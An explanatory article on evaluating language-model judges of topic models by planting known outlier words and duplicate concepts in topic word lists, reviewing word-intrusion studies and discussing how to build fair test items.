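# Testing language-model judges by planting outlier words and duplicate concepts

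## What the judge is asked to do, and why a known error is needed to test it

Researchers now use large language models, called judges in this role, to grade the output of other programs. One simple way to test a judge is to add an error to the material and count how often the judge finds it. The tester knows the right answer because the error is a planted defect. Two linked studies by Tan and D'Souza (2025) apply this idea to topic models, which are programs that sort large collections of text by theme. *Bridging the Evaluation Gap* tested three language models, and *Toward Purpose-oriented Topic Model Evaluation enabled by Large Language Models* extended the test to eight. In these studies, the judge looks at a short list of words and picks out what is wrong with it.

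### Topic lists and their two faults

A topic model takes a collection of documents and a number, K, of themes to look for. It returns K ranked lists of words, one per theme, and gives each document K weights for how strongly it belongs to each theme. Users normally read only the top ten words of a list, and "topic" here means those ten words. Nobody specifies the themes in advance, so the reader has to work out what the words have in common.

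One topic in the first study comes from 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of about 20,000 posts to internet discussion groups. Its words are science, evidence, theory, scientific, observation, scientist, fact, explain, bug and claim. Most people would call this "scientific reasoning" or something similar. A topic's coherence is the degree to which its words belong to one theme, and this list is quite coherent. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, treat coherence as a reader's sense that the words together point to a recognisable category, and they decline to formalise it further.

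The list also has two faults. The first is "bug", an outlier, meaning a word that does not fit the theme. All three judges in the first study (Mistral, Llama and Qwen, all openly available language models) flagged it, and Qwen also flagged "claim". "Bug" is a natural defect because the topic model produced it and nobody planted it as a test. The second fault is a duplicate concept, meaning a second word for a concept already in the list. "Science" and "scientific" arguably name one concept by the standard of Tan and D'Souza, who count "pray" and "prayer" as a repeated pair in a topic about religion.

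The harm from a duplicate is less obvious than the harm from an outlier, because two names for one thing are closely related and can make a list look more coherent. Five pairs of synonyms would look like a very coherent list but cover only five concepts, while ten different words from the same field would cover ten. In the second study, BERTopic, a topic model that clusters documents by numerical representations of their meaning, produced 52 topics from a set of tweets about New Year's resolutions. Of these, 35 received the highest possible coherence rating and 43 contained at least one synonym pair, so at least 26 topics had both. The synonym label is loose and covers pairs such as "bank" and "finance", so a stricter reader would find fewer pairs.

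The study's correlations show the same pattern. Tan and D'Souza adjusted all their measures so that a higher number meant a better topic. Coherence and variety ratings then had a correlation of −0.90, which means that more coherent topics tended to be more repetitive. At one point their discussion treats this figure as a sign that coherent topics avoid redundancy, but a negative correlation means the opposite, and their own results for BERTopic also contradict that reading. The judges may account for part of the effect, because the Qwen models tended to rate coherence low and variety high. But coherence scores computed without a language model also rose as the variety ratings fell, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.66.

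### Why language models took over the judging

Those other scores rest on word co-occurrence, and for years they were the standard way to grade a topic without asking anyone. The most common is normalized pointwise mutual information, or NPMI, which compares how often two words appear together with how often chance would bring them together:

NPMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) p(b) ) ] / ( −log p(a, b) )

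Here p(a) is the probability that word a appears in a passage of some reference collection, and p(a, b) is the probability that both words appear in the same passage. NPMI is 0 for words that appear together only as often as chance predicts, and approaches 1 for words that always appear together. If two words each occur in 1 per cent of passages, they would appear together by chance in 0.01 per cent. If they actually appear together in 0.5 per cent, their NPMI is log 50 divided by log 200, or about 0.74. A topic's score is the average NPMI of its word pairs.

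NPMI can give a high score to words that often appear together but don't form a theme. Tan and D'Souza cite an example from earlier work by Doogan and Buntine: red, wear, flag, blue, gold, black, tape, tie, green, iron. NPMI ranked this topic ninth of 60, but human annotators could not think of a label for it. NPMI can also give a low score to words that clearly belong together, because in a specialised or very small collection they may rarely appear in the same passage.

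People make that kind of mistake less easily, but they are slow and cost money. To choose the number of topics, analysts usually fit several models and read through the results. *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models* (Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes this process as hard to replicate and dependent on expensive expert labour. A language model offers something like a reader's judgement and needs only computing time. In the first of the 2025 studies, three judges together needed about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor to assess the coherence, repetition and diversity of a 50-topic model.

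Tan and D'Souza ask their judges for two kinds of answer about a topic. The first is a rating from 1 to 3. For coherence, 3 means a clear and unified theme. For repetitiveness, 3 means the least repetition and 1 the most. A user can't tell from a rating of 2 which words are at fault, so for each rating the judges also identify those words.

The companion measure for coherence is the outlier count. The judge lists the words that do not fit with the rest in five separate runs, and the topic's score is the number of words it names in at least three of them. The companion measure for repetitiveness is the duplicate count, for which the judge lists pairs of words that refer to exactly the same concept, excluding words that are only related or similar. Duplicate counts from the two studies are not directly comparable, because the first study counts words that have at least one duplicate in the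 list and the second counts pairs. A topic whose only repetition is "pray" and "prayer" scores 2 under the first definition and 1 under the second, while a topic with four names for one thing scores 4 and 6.

A good topic should have high ratings and low counts, but the first study gives reason to doubt the judges' counts. For the 50-topic BERTopic models of 20 Newsgroups, Mistral reported an average of 0.60 outliers per topic, Llama 1.47 and Qwen 1.92. The judges also disagreed about how BERTopic compared with the three rival topic models. Mistral and Qwen found fewer outliers in BERTopic's lists than in those of any rival, while Llama found more. The word lists alone don't show which judge is right, so checking a judge's counts requires knowing the correct answer beforehand.

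### Word intrusion as a test of topics

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) had already introduced a task with a known answer, to test whether topics mean anything to people. Most researchers at the time graded topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability that a trained model assigns to unseen documents. A model can do well on that measure while producing word lists nobody can interpret.

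In the word intrusion task of Chang and colleagues, the experimenter takes the five most probable words of a topic and adds a sixth, the intruder, which has a low probability in that topic and a high probability in another. The low probability makes the intruder unlikely to fit the theme, and the high probability elsewhere keeps people from rejecting it merely because it is rare. The experimenter then shuffles the six words and asks a person which one does not belong. Given dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, most people pick "apple" at once. Given car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, they find no theme and have to guess. The topic's score, which Chang and colleagues call model precision, is the share of people who choose the intruder. Guessing would give about one in six.

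Eight people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, completed each job of ten lists. The topics came from three kinds of topic model, each set to find 50, 100 and 150 topics in two collections, 8,447 articles from the New York Times and 10,000 from Wikipedia. The correlated topic model generally predicted unseen documents best but scored worst on this task. One New York Times topic had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" as its top words. Seven of the eight participants chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the topic model itself had put that word in the topic. They missed the planted intruder but found a real defect, so the topic deserved its poor score.

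Stammbach and colleagues gave the same work to a language model, the 2023 version of ChatGPT. They reused 300 topics, from three topic models and two text collections, for which Hoyle's team had already gathered human answers. Each topic had 15 ratings of relatedness on the 1 to 3 scale and 26 attempts at finding an intruder. They modelled ChatGPT's instructions on those the human workers had seen. They then compared each automatic method with the human results using Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two rankings agree. The table gives the figures for both collections together. C_v is a composite co-occurrence score built partly on NPMI. The last column shows how well people agreed with one another, which is a practical ceiling for any method.

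| Task | NPMI | C_v | ChatGPT | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating coherence | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Finding the intruder | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

ChatGPT came close to the ceiling on ratings but did slightly worse than plain word statistics on intrusion. Its overall accuracy at finding intruders was almost the same as people's (72.2 per cent against 71.2 per cent), but it succeeded on different topics than they did. Two judges can each find 72 intruders in 100 lists and have as few as 44 of them in common, so a similar average is weak evidence that they find the same ones.

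Stammbach and colleagues concluded that both results support the use of language models to evaluate coherence. That seems fair for the ratings but is generous for intrusion, although the comparison was hard, since it set ChatGPT against the co-occurrence scores at their best available settings. A side experiment in the same paper, which kept the topics the same and changed only the judge, matters more here. When FLAN-T5 XL, a smaller open model, replaced ChatGPT, the correlation with people fell from 0.59 to 0.25 on ratings and from 0.36 to 0.28 on intrusion. Two other small models gave largely negative results.

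Researchers still use intrusion for its original purpose, testing topic models. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) had five philosophy students each look for intruders in 330 word lists drawn from journals in the philosophy of science. The students found the intruder in 90 per cent of BERTopic's lists, the best result among six kinds of topic model, although BERTopic had the second-lowest C_v scores. Top2Vec, which also relies on numerical representations of meaning, had the highest C_v scores but the worst result with the students, at 69 per cent. The confidence intervals were wide, but the students' results are hard to reconcile with the C_v scores.

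Most work with language models as judges likewise tests the topic model rather than the judge. Tan and D'Souza present their outlier count as a simulation of word intrusion and use it to compare four topic models. Adhya and Sanyal (2025), in *S2WTM*, give evaluation by a language model as one reason to prefer their new topic model to older ones. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Reading Tea Leaves*, score a topic model by how well its words agree with words that a language model generates from the same documents. In each case, a fault in the language model would affect the topic model's grade without being noticed.

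### Turning the test on the judge

The planted-defect test uses the procedure of word intrusion to measure the judge instead of the topic. Tan and D'Souza insert an unrelated word, such as "Shakespeare", into a topic and ask the judge which words are inconsistent with the rest. If the topic was sound before the insertion, a miss is the judge's error. To test for duplicates, they choose a word already in the list, called the anchor word, and insert another word for the same concept, such as "xmas" for "Christmas". A judge's detection rate is the share of planted defects it finds. In the first study, the rates ranged from under a third to over nine tenths, depending on the judge and the defect.

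Both studies call these "adversarial tests". The tester deliberately corrupts the list in one known place, and a competent judge ought to notice. In computer security, the phrase instead suggests an attacker who crafts an input to fool the system.

The reversal is possible because finding an intruder depends on both the clarity of the theme and the ability of the person looking. Chang and colleagues assumed their participants were able, so they could treat the results as measurements of the topics. To support that assumption, they removed proper nouns from the texts before fitting the models, because success in early experiments had required too much encyclopedic knowledge. Prouteau and colleagues ran what was in effect a small planted-defect test of their students, mixing in some control lists with a very conspicuous intruder to check that the students were paying attention.

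A single miss can therefore mean a bad topic or a bad judge, and which is more likely depends on how good the judge is. Suppose that 80 per cent of topics are sound, that a strong judge finds the intruder in 95 per cent of sound topics, and that any judge faced with an incoherent topic guesses among six words. Out of 100 lists, the strong judge will miss about 4 intruders in sound topics and about 17 in incoherent ones, so roughly four misses in five point to a bad topic. A weak judge that finds only 60 per cent of intruders in sound topics will miss 32 there and the same 17 in incoherent ones. Only about a third of its misses point to a bad topic, so a user who trusts them will mostly be blaming the topic model for the judge's errors. To distinguish these two situations, the user needs to know the judge's detection rate on sound topics.

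It can do so only if the lists are sound, which the 2025 studies mostly assume. Tan and D'Souza describe inserting the outlier into a coherent list, but in both studies they sampled 100 topics from the topic models' output, and they describe no step for removing weak ones. In the first study, the judges counted an average of between 0.6 and 2.5 outliers per topic before any were planted. The scoring rule reduces the problem, since a judge that flags "bug" along with "Shakespeare" still gets credit for "Shakespeare". But the rule doesn't help when a list had no theme to begin with, because the planted word then stands out no more than the other words, and a miss caused by the topic model is counted as the judge's error.

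## Planting an outlier word

To keep the topic model's faults out of the judge's score, the tester has to deal with the list before choosing the word. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a topic at random from the topic model's output.
2. Check that its ten words share a theme.
3. Choose a word that lies outside the theme.
4. Add it to the list, so that the judge sees eleven words.
5. Shuffle the list.
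6. Ask the judge which words do not fit, and record every word it names.

Tan and D'Souza roughly follow this outline in both studies, but without the check. They chose one new word for each list by hand and do not say where in the list they put it.

Some intrusion tests replace a word instead of adding one. Chi, Ouyang and colleagues (2018), in *Topic representation*, replaced a randomly chosen word from a topic's top six with an intruder. This keeps the list's length constant, which matters if the instructions mention ten words. But adding a word is usually better for testing a judge, because the original words all stay and the altered list differs from its clean control only by the intruder.

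### Checking that the list is sound

Topics from real models often already contain words that don't fit. Chi and colleagues give an example about food from a 100-topic model of newsgroup posts. The topic's top ten words are food, gov, nasa, writes, eat, article, foods, don, apr and fat. Only four of them relate to food, and "don" is the first half of a "don't" that the cleaning software failed to recognise. If a tester planted "Shakespeare" here, it would be the seventh outlier in the list. A judge that named only the other six would score zero, even though it had understood the topic fairly well.

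This food topic is a bad case, but milder cases are common. In the second study by Tan and D'Souza, the eight judges named on average between 1.0 and 2.9 outliers per topic in topics with no planted outliers.

The judges were probably wrong about some of those words, which is why the judge under test can't check the lists. If the tester keeps only the lists in which that judge finds nothing wrong, those will be the lists whose themes it recognizes best, so it will find more planted words in them than in an ordinary sample. This selection also removes the lists that caused its false alarms, so its false-alarm rate will look lower than it is.

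Asking several other language models is of limited help because they can all make the same mistake. Tan and D'Souza print a topic from 20 Newsgroups with the words faq, soda, posting, berkeley, monthly, info, archive, associate, revision, document. All four of the smaller judges named "soda" as an outlier, but it very probably belongs there. The posts date from the early 1990s, when "soda" was the name of a computer at Berkeley that held a public file archive. The same four judges all named "clipper" in a topic about voice, modems, compression and phones. Clipper was an encryption chip for telephones that the US government proposed in 1993, and people on the newsgroups argued about it at length. A tester who trusted the unanimous votes would have rejected both lists for the wrong reason.

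The check therefore needs human readers, preferably ones who know the texts. Three readers could rate each list from 1 to 3 for coherence and mark any word that seems out of place. The tester would then keep only the lists that all three give the top rating and in which no word has more than one mark. When a word looks odd, the tester can search for it in the documents, which would have quickly answered the question about "soda".

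Reusing lists that people have already worked through saves some of this labour. Prouteau and colleagues released their annotated intrusion tasks, and if all five of their students found the intruder in a list, people can see its theme. Another option is to build lists from a reference work. *Automated Generation of Multilingual Clusters for the Evaluation of Distributed Representations* (Blair, Merhav and Barry, 2016) took its lists from Wikidata, a public database that sorts its entries into classes, so every member of a list belongs there by definition. Such lists are tidier than those a topic model produces, and a judge will probably do better on them than in normal use.

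Whatever the method, the tester should report how many topics failed the check. The detection rate measures the judge's performance on coherent lists, so it may not hold for a model that produces many incoherent ones.

### Choosing the word, from easy to hard

The only planted outlier that either 2025 study gives as an example is "Shakespeare", which the second study adds to a topic on renewable energy. That is about as easy to spot as an outlier can be. There are at least three harder kinds, and each measures something different.

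An unrelated name mainly shows whether the test works at all. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find the odd one out among five short stretches of protein. On 20 control items with a known answer, it scored 0.17, slightly worse than guessing. They had limited its replies to 16 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and when they raised the limit to 512, the score rose to 0.97. Without easy items, a tester could mistake a fault like this for a weak judge. Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2017), in *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation*, included a similar control in a test where people had to spot a whole topic that did not suit a document. Their easy intruder was ten words drawn at random from the vocabulary.

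The standard intruder in word intrusion is a word that is prominent in another topic. Prouteau and colleagues require it to rank in the bottom half of the topic's own words and in the top tenth for at least one other topic. *Interactive Topic Modeling with Anchor Words* (2019) used lists of ten words, close to the length considered here, and took the intruder from another topic's top ten. *Tell, Don't Show* (Lucy, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) worked with whole topics and also required an intruder to be prominent elsewhere, because a junk topic would be trivial to spot. Such an outlier tests whether the judge can work out the theme and notice an ordinary word from a different one. It also resembles a fault that topic models produce themselves. For example, the first study by Tan and D'Souza includes a computing topic with "keyboard", "window", "output" and "drug".

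A word from a related topic is harder to spot, so it tests how finely the judge can distinguish themes. *A Rank-Based Similarity Metric for Word Embeddings* (2018) points out that an outlier need not be unrelated to the other words, only less similar to them in some property that they prominently share. Blair and colleagues used the structure of Wikidata to control how close their outliers were. They took the nearest from a sibling class, the next from a cousin class and the furthest from at least seven steps away. The outliers for their list of mobile operating systems include iPhoto, which is Apple software but not an operating system. To find a related topic in a topic model, the tester can use a method that Prouteau and colleagues applied to a separate task. They averaged the numerical representations of each topic's top 50 words and looked for the topic with the most similar average.

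The hardest source of outlier words is the topic itself. A topic model ranks its whole vocabulary for every topic, so the tester can take a word from well below the top ten, but that word may belong in the topic. In the food topic above, "taste" is 14th and "eating" is 16th, while "nasa" is third. If a tester planted "eating" as an outlier and the judge passed over it, the answer key would wrongly count that as an error. Low-ranked words are usable only when people agree that they don't fit. Even then, the result partly measures whether the judge agrees with the topic model's ranking, so it makes sense to report results for these words separately.

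Chi and colleagues compared three of these sources on ordinary top-word lists. Instead of human participants, they used an automatic detector, built in an earlier study to imitate human answers, to pick the intruder from each list of six words. On newsgroup topics, it found about 80 per cent of intruders drawn from the whole vocabulary, about 77 per cent of those drawn from the top words of other topics, and about 61 per cent of those drawn from ranks 91 to 100 of the same topic. On Wikipedia topics, the gap between the first two sources was much wider, with over 93 per cent found for the first and less than 70 per cent for the second. These figures are weak evidence of how a current language model would do, but they suggest that the effect of the intruder's source depends on the collection.

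### Removing clues other than meaning

A planted word can also stand out for reasons unrelated to the theme. A capitalized "Shakespeare" stands out in a lowercase list, as does a rare word among common ones or a verb among nouns. If the tester always adds the planted word at the end, a judge can get a perfect score by naming the last word. Shuffling each list prevents this, and in a run of 110 lists the tester can balance the positions exactly by putting the planted word in each of the eleven positions ten times.

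Prouteau and colleagues required the intruder to be about as common in the texts as the topic's own top words. Blair and colleagues excluded obscure outliers and also controlled for spelling. In their original list of football clubs, 80 per cent of the names ended in "F.C.", so any outlier without those letters would have been obvious. They switched to the names people most often use and rejected lists in which more than three names still began or ended alike. None of these studies reports matching parts of speech, but doing so is easy and removes another clue.

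Jedryszek and Crook's experiment shows how much such a clue can matter. Over 5,640 trials, their language-model judge found the intruder 34.3 per cent of the time. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids in each stretch of protein found it 36.3 per cent of the time. Of the 17 patterns that passed the test with the model as judge, 16 also passed with the rule. The judge may still have used some knowledge of biology, which the rule did not, but the test could not show this. Jedryszek and Crook recommend that anyone interested in the wider biological context choose intruders with matching amino acids.

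Before running the judge, the tester can quickly check whether rules that ignore meaning find the planted word, such as picking the rarest word, the longest word or the only verb. Each rule should find it in about one list in eleven, as random guessing would. If the rarest-word rule finds it in four lists out of ten, the tester needs different words.

### How much the choices change the score

The clearest recent evidence comes from *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026). Majer and colleagues grouped sentences from Goodreads book reviews into clusters by meaning, then tested whether the clusters made sense. For each cluster, they showed GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, four sentences from the cluster and one from another, and asked it to find the intruder. The four sentences were either the ones nearest the cluster's centre or a random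 selection, and the intruder came from either the nearest neighbouring cluster or a random one. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

| Sentences from the cluster | Intruder from a random cluster | Intruder from the nearest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest the centre | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Random | 77.4% | 72.4% |

The same judge could therefore have a detection rate of 72 or 95 per cent, depending on how the researchers built the items. The choice of cluster members affected the rate much more than the choice of intruder. Using random sentences instead of central ones lowered the rate by 17 to 22 percentage points, while using a close intruder instead of a distant one lowered it by at most 5 points, and by almost nothing when the theme was clear.

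This test used sentences, and word lists may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that checking the list deserves at least as much effort as choosing the outlier word. A topic's top ten words are more like the central sentences than the random ones, since they are the words the model associates most strongly with the theme. But a muddled topic is more like the random sentences in the bottom row.

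The judge lost some points because the clusters themselves were flawed. Majer and colleagues checked the errors by hand and give an example. Most of the sentences in the cluster recommended reading a book before you die, but one questioned why the book was on such lists at all. The judge picked that sentence as the outlier. The planted sentence, from a reader who counted the book among the year's favourites, fitted the cluster better.

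Results can depend on the individual intruder as well as its source. *Topics in the Haystack* (2023), which proposes several automatic measures built on intruder words, recommends repeating each measure with different random intruders and averaging the results. One of these measures, the average similarity between the intruder and the topic's words, can also help a tester estimate in advance how hard a planted word will be to spot, but only roughly. Prouteau and colleagues calculated a similar figure for their lists and found that people did slightly worse when the intruder was more similar to the topic. The correlation was −0.145, which accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in their results. They still advise controlling similarity beforehand, so that some topic models don't get easier intruders than others.

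### What people can find

A judge's detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do on the same lists. Blair and colleagues note that people scored almost perfectly on an earlier set of eight hand-made topics, and they attribute this largely to the set's small size and the choice of topics. On their own much broader lists, people gave the right answer only 68.9 per cent of the time, even though they could consult Wikipedia.

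To find out whether the lists were at fault, Blair and colleagues then chose 15 of them by hand and gave them to six people. The score rose to 93 per cent, with each person missing one list. Five of the six missed the same one, a list of books with an outlier from the nearest class. Three of them couldn't tell from Wikipedia whether the outlier was a book, and the other two confused one of the titles with a Broadway show. An item that nearly everyone misses is probably unfair, and the tester should remove it before giving the set to a judge.

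For specialised texts, the best baseline here is the work of Prouteau and colleagues on philosophy of science. Their students saw only five words at a time and agreed with one another about 80 per cent of the time. Scores ranged from 69 to 90 per cent across families of models, and more widely across individual models. The students found every intruder in a BERTopic model with 10 topics, but 82 per cent in one with 54 topics. Their lowest score was 61 per cent, for a Top2Vec model with 25 topics. Scores tended to fall as the number of topics rose, but Prouteau and colleagues consider their evidence too limited to establish a trend.

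So a judge that misses one outlier in five in a technical field may be doing about as well as a trained student. The comparison is rough, because the students' scores also reflect incoherent topics, and a list of eleven words has more context and more wrong answers than a list of five. It is better to give people a sample of the same lists the judge will see, especially those with hard outliers.

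### An example with three planted words

Tan and D'Souza give this topic from 20 Newsgroups: printer, deskjet, ink, laserwriter, toner, printing, laserjet, inkjet, adobe, epson. The theme is clearly computer printers. Even "adobe" fits, because Adobe created PostScript, the language that Apple's LaserWriter printers used. The list has several near-duplicates, which would be a problem for a different test but not for this one.

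For an easy outlier, the tester can plant "shakespeare", in lower case. If the judge misses it, the tester should first read the raw reply. The judge may have misunderstood the format or run out of space, or the tester's software may have failed to read a correct answer. Until the tester rules out these explanations, the miss is not evidence about the judge's grasp of meaning.

"Church" would work as a middling outlier. It comes from a religion topic in the same collection and is a common noun like "printer" and "ink", though the tester should still compare their frequencies. The theme of this list is so clear that missing the outlier would be a real failure. If the judge does miss it, the words it picks instead may help explain why. For instance, a judge that picks "adobe" may have treated it as a kind of brick despite the theme.

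The hard outlier can come from a topic about monitors in the same study. The topic's words are monitor, screen, centris, adapter, mac, viewsonic, resolution, spec, vram and cable. Most of these would be poor choices because they also fit printers. Printers have a resolution and need a cable, and a Mac can connect to a LaserWriter. "Viewsonic" is better because it is a hardware brand, like "epson", but is known for monitors.

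A judge may miss "viewsonic" for at least two reasons. It may not associate the brand with monitors, or it may be using a broader theme such as "computer equipment", which the word fits. Planting "monitor" in a fresh copy of the list helps to separate these explanations, because spotting it takes no knowledge of brands. A judge that finds "monitor" but not "viewsonic" probably lacks that knowledge. A judge that misses both is probably using the broader theme, which is an error if the user wants to know whether a model separates printers from monitors. The broader theme is enough for a user who is sorting posts into computing and religion.

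Each kind of outlier needs many lists, ideally the same lists for every kind, so that a difference in the score comes from the planted word and not from the topic. If a judge finds the planted word in 80 of 100 lists, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, assuming the lists are independent. That is precise enough to distinguish a judge that can find "viewsonic" from one that finds nothing harder than "shakespeare", but not to rank two judges a few points apart.

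## Planting a duplicate concept

To plant an outlier, a tester needs a word that doesn't fit. To plant a duplicate, the tester needs a word that fits well but repeats one already there:

1. Draw one of the topic's ten words at random. This is the anchor word.
2. Choose by hand another word for the same concept.
3. Add it to the list and shuffle.
4. Record the two words as a pair in the answer key.
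5. Ask the judge which words name the same concept, and record every pair it reports.

In their first study, Tan and D'Souza drew the anchor at random and chose its duplicate by hand. In their second, they gave the judge credit only if it paired the planted word with the intended anchor, and ignored any other pairs. In both studies, the question also named the anchor.

Drawing words at random keeps the tester from using only words with obvious synonyms, but some words have none. In the printer topic above, for example, "epson" and "adobe" are company names with no synonyms. A tester who draws one of them has to draw again, which biases the test towards common words that have synonyms. The tester should report how many draws failed.

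An anchor that already has a duplicate in its topic causes a different problem. One religion topic in the first study contains both "faith" and "belief". If the tester draws "faith" and adds "creed", a judge could reasonably pair "faith" with "belief" instead. That answer would count as a miss because the first study's question allows only one partner. The tester can avoid this by reading the other nine words before accepting an anchor.

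### Deciding what counts as the same

People usually agree that "Shakespeare" doesn't belong in a topic on renewable energy, but they agree much less about whether two things are the same. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) studied a chatbot companion that kept notes about itself and was supposed to merge repeated ones. Two members of the research team each read 100 pairs of notes and decided whether there was any point in storing the second note given the first. One marked 36 pairs as redundant and the other marked 24, with only nine pairs in common. They agreed on 58 of the 100 pairs, compared with about 57 expected if they had marked pairs at random at those rates.

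Those notes were whole sentences in Japanese, and single words should be easier. But ratings of single words can differ widely when raters have different ideas of similarity. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two sets of human ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. "Breakfast" and "dinner" scored 0.941 for similarity in one set and 0.149 in the other. Raters in the first set gave higher scores to words that belong to the same category, while raters in the second gave lower scores to words that can't replace each other. Both scores are reasonable under their own definitions of similarity, so a tester has to choose one definition and keep to it.

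Tan and D'Souza are not fully consistent about what counts as a duplicate. Their instruction to the judges uses the strict definition, but their description of the measure in the second study also allows "nearly identical" concepts and "highly overlapping meaning in context". If a tester picked duplicates by the looser description, a judge would lose points for following the strict instruction.

Substitution is a workable test for the strict version. Two words are duplicates if a reader could swap one for the other in the documents behind the topic, adjusting the grammar if needed, without changing the meaning. "Breakfast" and "dinner" are not duplicates by this test. "Client" and "customer" are duplicates in a collection of business letters, but not in posts about computer networks, where a client is a program. The tester therefore needs to look at the documents as well as the word list.

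### Kinds of duplicate

The table applies the substitution test to five kinds of pair that a tester might consider.

| Kind of pair | Example | Exactly the same concept? |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling variant or abbreviation | christmas, xmas | Yes |
| Two forms of one word | pray, prayer | Usually, though a strict reader could object |
| Synonyms | begin, start | Yes, if the documents use both in that sense |
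| Brand and type of product | deskjet, inkjet | No |
| Narrower and broader term | marathon, run | No |

Spelling variants and abbreviations are the safest choice because there is little doubt that they express the same concept as the original word. Topic models also produce them naturally. One tweet topic in the second study contains both "marathontraining" and "marathontraine", and another contains "hashtagoftheweek" and "hashtagofthe".

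Word forms such as "pray" and "prayer" are slightly less clear. Praying is an act and a prayer is what someone says while doing it, so a strict reader could call them two concepts. Tan and D'Souza count them as one, which makes sense for topic lists because "prayer" adds almost nothing to "pray". But a judge can find these pairs by comparing letters, so their results should be kept separate from those for pairs such as "begin" and "start", which look nothing alike.

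Xiao and colleagues have already compiled lists of 50 synonym pairs, one list for each of their text collections, and checked that both words in each pair occur in the collection. Their business and news list includes "increase" and "rise", "company" and "firm", and "begin" and "start". They call these strict synonyms, but the list also includes "income" and "revenue". In company accounts, revenue is the money coming in and net income is what remains after costs, so this pair would be a poor choice for a topic about corporate earnings.

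WordNet, a large database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, offers many more candidates. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) drew 1,000 synonym pairs from it, and 1,000 pairs for each of several other relations, including opposites and broader and narrower terms. WordNet can therefore supply both duplicates and words that only look like duplicates. But it groups words by sense, so two synonyms may share a sense that never comes up in the tester's documents.

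The last two kinds in the table fail because one word covers more than the other. DeskJet is Hewlett-Packard's line of inkjet printers, but Epson makes inkjets too, so "inkjet" covers more than "deskjet". Likewise, "run" covers more than "marathon" because most runs are not marathons. Some brand names are harder to classify because people use them as ordinary words, as with "xerox" for a photocopy. Such pairs are best left out of the main score.

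*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) uses a broader definition of a duplicate. Its instructions for a judge that looks for redundant concepts in a list treat "Fisheries" and "Fishing" as redundant, and also "Tax incentives" and "Tax law", because one includes the other. This rule is sensible for someone who wants a list without overlaps. Under it, "marathon" and "run" would also be a correct answer. Detection rates from tests with different rules are therefore not comparable, and a judge's instructions need to state which rule applies.

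### Where the judges draw the line

Tan and D'Souza print the pairs that the three judges in the first study reported for three topics. Nobody had planted anything in these lists.

| Topic words | Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| faith, scripture, religion, moral, good, point, christian, church, belief, doctrine | faith–belief, christian–church | faith–religion, christian–church, doctrine–scripture | faith–belief, scripture–doctrine |
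| disease, patient, health, medical, child, year, drug, treatment, adult, number | patient–adult, child–adult | disease–health, patient–adult, child–patient, treatment–drug | disease–treatment, medical–drug |
| client, search, directory, package, software, file, mail, fax, database, project | client–customer, mail–email | client–directory, search–package, software–project | None |

Of the 18 pairs made up of words from the lists, only "faith" and "belief", which two judges reported, comes close to passing the substitution test. "Faith" and "religion" is arguable. The other pairs are only related. Churches are Christian institutions, some patients are adults, a drug is one kind of treatment, and disease and health are close to opposites. Tan and D'Souza suggest that Llama paired "search" with "package" because one can search a package. All three judges were instructed to exclude words that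 were only related, but they mostly did not, apart from Qwen's answer on the third topic.

Mistral's two answers on the third topic, "customer" and "email", are a different kind of error because neither word is in the list. "Email" is a good synonym for "mail" in a newsgroup, but "customer" is probably the wrong synonym for "client", which seems to mean a piece of software in this topic. Mistral may have generated synonyms from its own vocabulary instead of selecting them from the list.

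If a tester had drawn "mail" as the anchor and planted "email", Mistral would probably have reported the pair and received credit, even though it reports the same pair when "email" is not on the list. To catch this, the tester should also show the judge the unaltered list and flag any answer that contains a word not on it.

The four smaller judges were similarly loose on the second study's printer topic. Three paired "deskjet" with "inkjet", and all four paired "laserwriter" with "laserjet", even though Apple's LaserWriter and Hewlett-Packard's LaserJet were competing laser printers. Gemma also paired "printer" with "printing", which is defensible because they are two forms of a word. Llama paired "ink" with "inkjet", which share letters, but one is a liquid and the other is a machine. Qwen paired "laserwriter" with "inkjet" and "epson" with "adobe", and both pairs are wrong under any of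 the rules above.

The same judges had weaker candidates for a duplicate in the newsgroup topic that contains "soda". Three judges paired "document" with "archive", and three paired "faq" with "info". An archive holds documents and a FAQ contains information, but the two words in each pair name different concepts.

For the tweets about New Year's resolutions, Tan and D'Souza list word pairs from six BERTopic topics and label some of them by type. They call "account" and "wallet" functional duplicates, and describe "bank" and "finance", and "marathon" and "run", as hierarchical links. These labels imply that the words are not synonyms. They do list "God" and "jesus" as synonyms, which many Christians would accept as theology, but the words are not interchangeable in most sentences. They also list "dropthebabyweight" and "twinkie" as synonyms, although a Twinkie is a snack cake. "Loseweight"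 and "shed" is a better example, since people who talk about dieting do use "shed" in that sense.

For the running topic, the list of patterns gives only "marathon" and "run". It leaves out the clearest duplicate, "marathontraining" and "marathontraine". The list is a selection of examples, so the omission doesn't prove that the judges missed that pair, but it makes the list a poor guide to what a strict judge ought to find.

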